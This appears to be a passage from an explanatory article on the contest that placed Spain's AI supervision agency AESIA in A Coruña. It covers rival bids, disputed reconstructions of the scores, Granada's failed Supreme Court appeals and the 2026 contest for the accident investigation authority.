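The government of Castile and León issued a favourable report on both Salamanca and Segovia and promised financial help if either won. Avilared, a local news site, reported no order of preference between them, although the criteria required one. The government's arguments were mostly about the region as a whole: four public universities, a network of technology centres with more than 300 AI researchers, the national cybersecurity institute and a supercomputing centre. The last two are in the city of León, which was bidding for the space agency instead.

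**Ourense** had been trying to build a reputation in AI before the contest. In March 2020 it agreed with the province, the Xunta and two universities to open an AI centre that summer, esmartcity.es (2020) reported. But by the time bidding closed in 2022, the Xunta was backing A Coruña.

The cabinet's decision lists Gijón, Guadalajara, Jerez de la Frontera, Onda, Sant Cugat del Vallès, Tenerife and Zaragoza as bidders but does not describe their arguments. In July 2026 the government chose Zaragoza over Barcelona, Granada and other cities as the seat of the public health agency, according to Ara.

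## Where the two sides disagree and how the challenge in court ended

### The charge of a partisan choice

Granada's city council and university both appealed to the Supreme Court against the choice of A Coruña, and lost. The judgment came about a year after the decision. The Andalusian government and Granada's provincial council then accused the Spanish government of having made a "partidista" (partisan) choice, according to the local news site Ahora Granada. Marifrán Carazo of the PP, who had succeeded Francisco Cuenca as the city's mayor, called the judgment "injusta" (unjust).

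Party allegiance alone does not explain the result. In December 2022 Granada and A Coruña each had a Socialist mayor and a PP regional government, while Alicante had a PP mayor and a Socialist regional president. A Socialist-led cabinet trying to help its party's mayors could have picked Granada as easily as A Coruña, and one trying to help its party's regional presidents would have picked Alicante.

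The critics had a stronger case about who took the decision. Central government officials scored the bids, and central government members made up the whole consultative commission. On the day of the decision, the Ministerio de Política Territorial described the assessment as objective and technical and stressed that the commission had been unanimous. That unanimity is weak evidence of independence, because every member represented the same government.

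The government had a better defence in its marking method. In the assessment, published in the BOE, the economic ministry said it had marked the bids in a similar way to the science ministry's marking for the space agency, including the five bands. That makes it less likely that officials designed the scale to suit A Coruña. But the ministry did not say when it agreed the scale, so it is unclear whether officials settled it before they read the bids.

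The Council of Ministers also said the contest was a success for every town that had entered, even the losing ones, because preparing a bid had made each one examine its strengths and weaknesses and would leave it with new projects.

### Whether the highest-scoring bid won

Ahora Granada reported that Antonio Sanz, a minister in the Andalusian government, wanted a procedure that was "justa, baremada y con unos criterios objetivos" (fair, scored and with objective criteria). The AESIA contest had a scoring scale, but bidders saw it only with the decision. The published texts omit the marks, so they do not show which of the three excellent bids came first.

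In its published assessment, the ministry listed the best bids as "Granada, Alicante, A Coruña", which could be a ranking with Granada first. The ministry labelled its list of all sixteen bids as alphabetical, and a few lines after naming the best three it put their individual reports in alphabetical order and said so. The list of the best three has no such label. However, its order is also exactly reverse alphabetical, and three names can appear in only six orders, so a coincidence would not be surprising. The commission named the three alphabetically.

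El Independiente de Granada, another local news site, hosts a spreadsheet that converts the ministry's wording into points. It gives A Coruña 83.6, Alicante 83.5 and Granada 79. These totals are an unofficial reconstruction, and the spreadsheet has no named author, date or explanation of its method.

The individual marks still show how its author scored the cities. "Excellent", "optimal", "maximum" and "very positive" all earn full marks. Where the ministry listed evidence without a grade, the city usually gets 2 out of 3. The author also used fractions, although the ministry's scale has only whole marks. A Coruña lost 0.2 points for unemployment and another 0.2 for its missing offer on set-up costs, and Alicante lost half a point for not listing its research groups in detail.

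A Coruña's lead of a tenth of a point depends on several doubtful choices:

- **Set-up costs.** A Coruña's bid did not mention this 3-point item, so on the ministry's scale it should have earned 0. That takes off a further 2.8 points and leaves the city on 80.8.
- **Unemployment.** As a claim without data, A Coruña's statement about jobs should have earned 1 point, not 2.8. With this correction as well, A Coruña falls to 79, level with Granada.
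- **The building.** The ministry stated no grade for the buildings in A Coruña and Granada. The author gave A Coruña 6 points, using the word "optimal" from the commission's opinion, and Granada 4. The commission did not grade Granada's building, so Granada had no chance of a similar improvement.
- **Language-processing research.** None of the three cities received a stated grade. A Coruña has 3 points in the spreadsheet and the other two have 2. That single point is ten times A Coruña's lead over Alicante.

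The table shows how much the totals change under different readings. Every row after the first includes the correction for set-up costs, and rows from the third on also include the correction for unemployment.

| Reading of the published wording | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet as it stands | 83.6 | 83.5 | 79 |
| Missing set-up offer scored 0 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 79 |
| Unsupported employment claim scored 1 | 79 | 83.5 | 79 |
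| Full marks wherever the ministry stated no grade | 80 | 86.5 | 87 |
| 2 out of 3 for "very positive" and for items without a grade | 73 | 76 | 78 |

The scores in the fourth row are generous to every city, but Granada gains most because the ministry left more of its criteria ungraded. The last row uses only the ministry's wording, not the commission's. It is arguably closer to the scale, which gives a higher mark for excellence than for meeting a criterion, so "very positive" and "excellent" should not earn the same points. Under this reading, A Coruña and Alicante each get 6 of the 9 points for their Article 6.5 commitments.

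The last row also gives the same order as the ministry's list of the best bids: Granada, Alicante, A Coruña. This is suggestive, but A Coruña would reach 79 and overtake both rivals if it had full marks for unemployment, its building, its research groups in related fields and its language-processing research. The ministry praised the city on all four, so officials could have given it full marks.

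All fifteen totals in the table fall within the excellence band, so every reading is consistent with the one official result, that all three bids were excellent. Only the ministry's original marks, not the published wording, could show whether the highest-scoring bid won.

### Whether the neediest finalist should have won

Granada's other argument, which does not depend on the totals, is that a city with more than twice A Coruña's unemployment rate had the stronger claim if the policy was meant to correct territorial imbalance.

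This difference had little effect under the scoring scale. Even if A Coruña received only 1 point for its unsupported claim, Granada could gain no more than 2 points on unemployment.

The ministry's wording reduced the difference further. The ministry rated Granada excellent on unemployment because the rate was so high. In the BOE text on A Coruña, it wrote that the city's lower rate left it better placed on inequality among residents than cities with higher unemployment, and rated it "optimal". Officials thus cited high unemployment to support one bid and low unemployment to support another, under a criterion that the decree had tied to need. When the commission corrected A Coruña's rating, it did not say how many points the city lost or which criteria made up for them.

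The government could reply that the seat also had to suit the agency's work, so need was never the only test. The Supreme Court has since accepted that dispersing state bodies must be reconciled with effectiveness and suitability for the sector, according to BOE's *Orden PJC/582/2026, de 9 de junio* (2026), the decision on the seat of Spain's accident investigation authority. This argument is a good answer to a poor town with no AI researchers or firms, but a much weaker one to Granada, whose university was a leading centre of AI research.

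A second reply is that balance can mean the distribution of state institutions as well as of income and jobs. The commission relied on this when it argued that Galicia had too few state bodies, but it did not compare Galicia with Andalusia or the Valencian Community, the regions of the other two finalists. This supports giving Galicia a state body, but not choosing it over those regions.

Another possible argument against Granada was that the cabinet chose Seville for the space agency at the same meeting, so choosing Granada for AESIA would have put both new agencies in Andalusia. That is a serious objection under a policy of spreading institutions around the country. However, the commission did not use this argument in its opinion on AESIA, and the argument would have supported Alicante as much as A Coruña.

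### How much freedom the cabinet had

The decree let the Council of Ministers choose a lower-scoring bid, but it still had to follow the procedure, apply the published criteria and give reasons. The dispute over its discretion is mainly about how good those reasons had to be.

Article 6.7 of the decree requires the commission to prepare an opinion analysing "las posibles sedes" (the possible seats), in the plural. The commission's opinion in the BOE names all sixteen candidates and identifies the three excellent ones, but it analyses only A Coruña in detail and does not mention Alicante or Granada again. It compares A Coruña with other bids only on unemployment, where A Coruña did worse.

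The economic ministry's assessment contains separate reports on the three finalists and does not compare them. It explains why A Coruña was a good candidate, but not why it was better than the other two.

The commission also strengthened the ministry's case in places. The ministry had treated roads as equal for every bid, but the commission presented Galicia's dense road network as one of A Coruña's strengths and added the city's port. It also rated the building "optimal", a grade the ministry had not given. These changes don't alter the facts, but they make the opinion read more like a justification of a choice already made than a comparison of three candidates.

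In the government's favour, the decree does not require the commission to explain its view of each losing bid. The commission attached the ministry's assessment to its opinion, which gave the losing finalists, but not the other thirteen bidders, some account of how officials had judged them.

In the 2026 decision on the accident investigation authority, the commission wrote that the government must respect the procedure, principles and criteria the decree sets for the choice, but keeps the discretion that comes with organising its own administration. On that discretion, it cited Supreme Court judgment 1679/2023 of 13 December 2023, which treated the choice of a seat as an internal decision of the state. The BOE text does not identify the agency involved in that case.

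*El control de los actos administrativos en la jurisprudencia*, by Picón Arranz, Domínguez Martín and colleagues, also lists the AESIA decision as a discretionary act, in a chapter on case law dated April 2024. A court may annul such an act because the administration broke a binding rule or misused its power, which the book elsewhere distinguishes from replacing the administration's view of the best option with the court's own. Granada therefore probably could not have won just by proving it had the better bid. It needed to show a breach of the rules, a misuse of power or reasons so poor that the decision became arbitrary.

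### Granada's appeals to the Supreme Court

The city council's appeal (2/78/2023) and the university's (2/85/2023) both challenged the order of 5 December 2022 announcing the choice of A Coruña. On 16 March 2023 the government agreed to send the file to the Fourth Section of the court's administrative chamber, according to BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023). Anyone with a legitimate interest in upholding the decision had nine days from publication of the notice to join the case as a defendant.

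The university's appeal was significant because the university had helped prepare Granada's bid and was the strongest part of the city's case. Its involvement also meant that the challenge did not come only from politicians.

The city council asked the court to suspend the decision. The judges refused because they saw no risk that the situation would become irreversible before they gave judgment, Ahora Granada reported. An association also made a request, but the judges did not examine its merits because they found the association had no standing.

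Later events support the court's view of the risk. A Coruña and the state signed their agreement on La Terraza only after the judgment, and AESIA's staff moved into offices in the city later still, so the state would have had little to undo if Granada had won. But the refusal did allow the government to keep preparing the agency with A Coruña as its seat while the case continued.

The court then rejected the challenge. According to Ahora Granada, it held that the final, reasoned choice belonged to the Council of Ministers. The outlet described the Council's decision as a year old at the time, which puts the judgment around the end of 2023. Judgment 1679/2023 fits that date, but the same section of the court was also hearing appeals about the space agency, so that judgment may concern one of those appeals instead.

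The court's reasoning concerns who had the power to choose, and does not depend on A Coruña having had the highest score or the strongest claim based on need. The judgment therefore left the choice of seat in place without making the reconstructed totals any more certain. Carazo's complaint of injustice is compatible with the court's finding that the cabinet could decide, because a government can make a lawful choice that many people consider unfair.

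### The space agency and later contests

The space agency's seat led to at least three challenges before the same section. The region of Aragon brought the first, and began earlier than Granada did. Its appeal, number 952/2022, at first challenged the opening of the contest, according to BOE (2023). Aragon then extended the appeal to the choice of Seville, according to a later BOE notice. Granada, by contrast, had taken part in the AESIA contest under the published criteria and contested the result in its two appeals.

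Teruel Existe, a political movement from the Aragonese province of Teruel, brought another appeal over the space agency, according to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de marzo de 2023* (2023). The town council of Cebreros, in the province of Ávila, brought a third (BOE, 2023). The first two contests under the decree were therefore both challenged in court, even though the government had introduced the procedure to make such decisions more transparent and objective.

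The government has kept the procedure but changed how it explains the results. The 2026 contest to host the accident investigation authority drew only two bids, from Córdoba and Málaga. This time the Ministry of Transport inspected both buildings, and the commission compared the bids under almost every heading. It rated the cities equal on cohesion, public services, unemployment and depopulation, so the decision depended on practical matters.

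| | Córdoba | Málaga |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Office block attached to the football stadium | Finished office building in a technology park |
| Terms | Free for up to 75 years | About 293,000 euros a year before tax, for up to eight years |
| Work needed | About 3 million euros and at least two years for the permanent offices | About 100,000 euros and eight months |
| High-speed trains to Madrid | More than 35 a day, about two hours | About 12 a day, mostly about three hours |
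| Regional government's support | No | Yes |

On 9 June 2026 the Council of Ministers chose Córdoba, although the commission had doubts about the building. It feared that a football stadium would be an unsuitable place to meet the families of accident victims. The cabinet gave the city a year to propose somewhere better and said it could reopen the contest if they failed to agree.

The decision in the BOE contains no scores or weights, and the Ministry of Transport's assessment is not attached. In that respect the government published less than it had for AESIA. But it did explain the weaknesses of both bids side by side, which the commission had not done for A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. This was also a much easier task with only two candidates.
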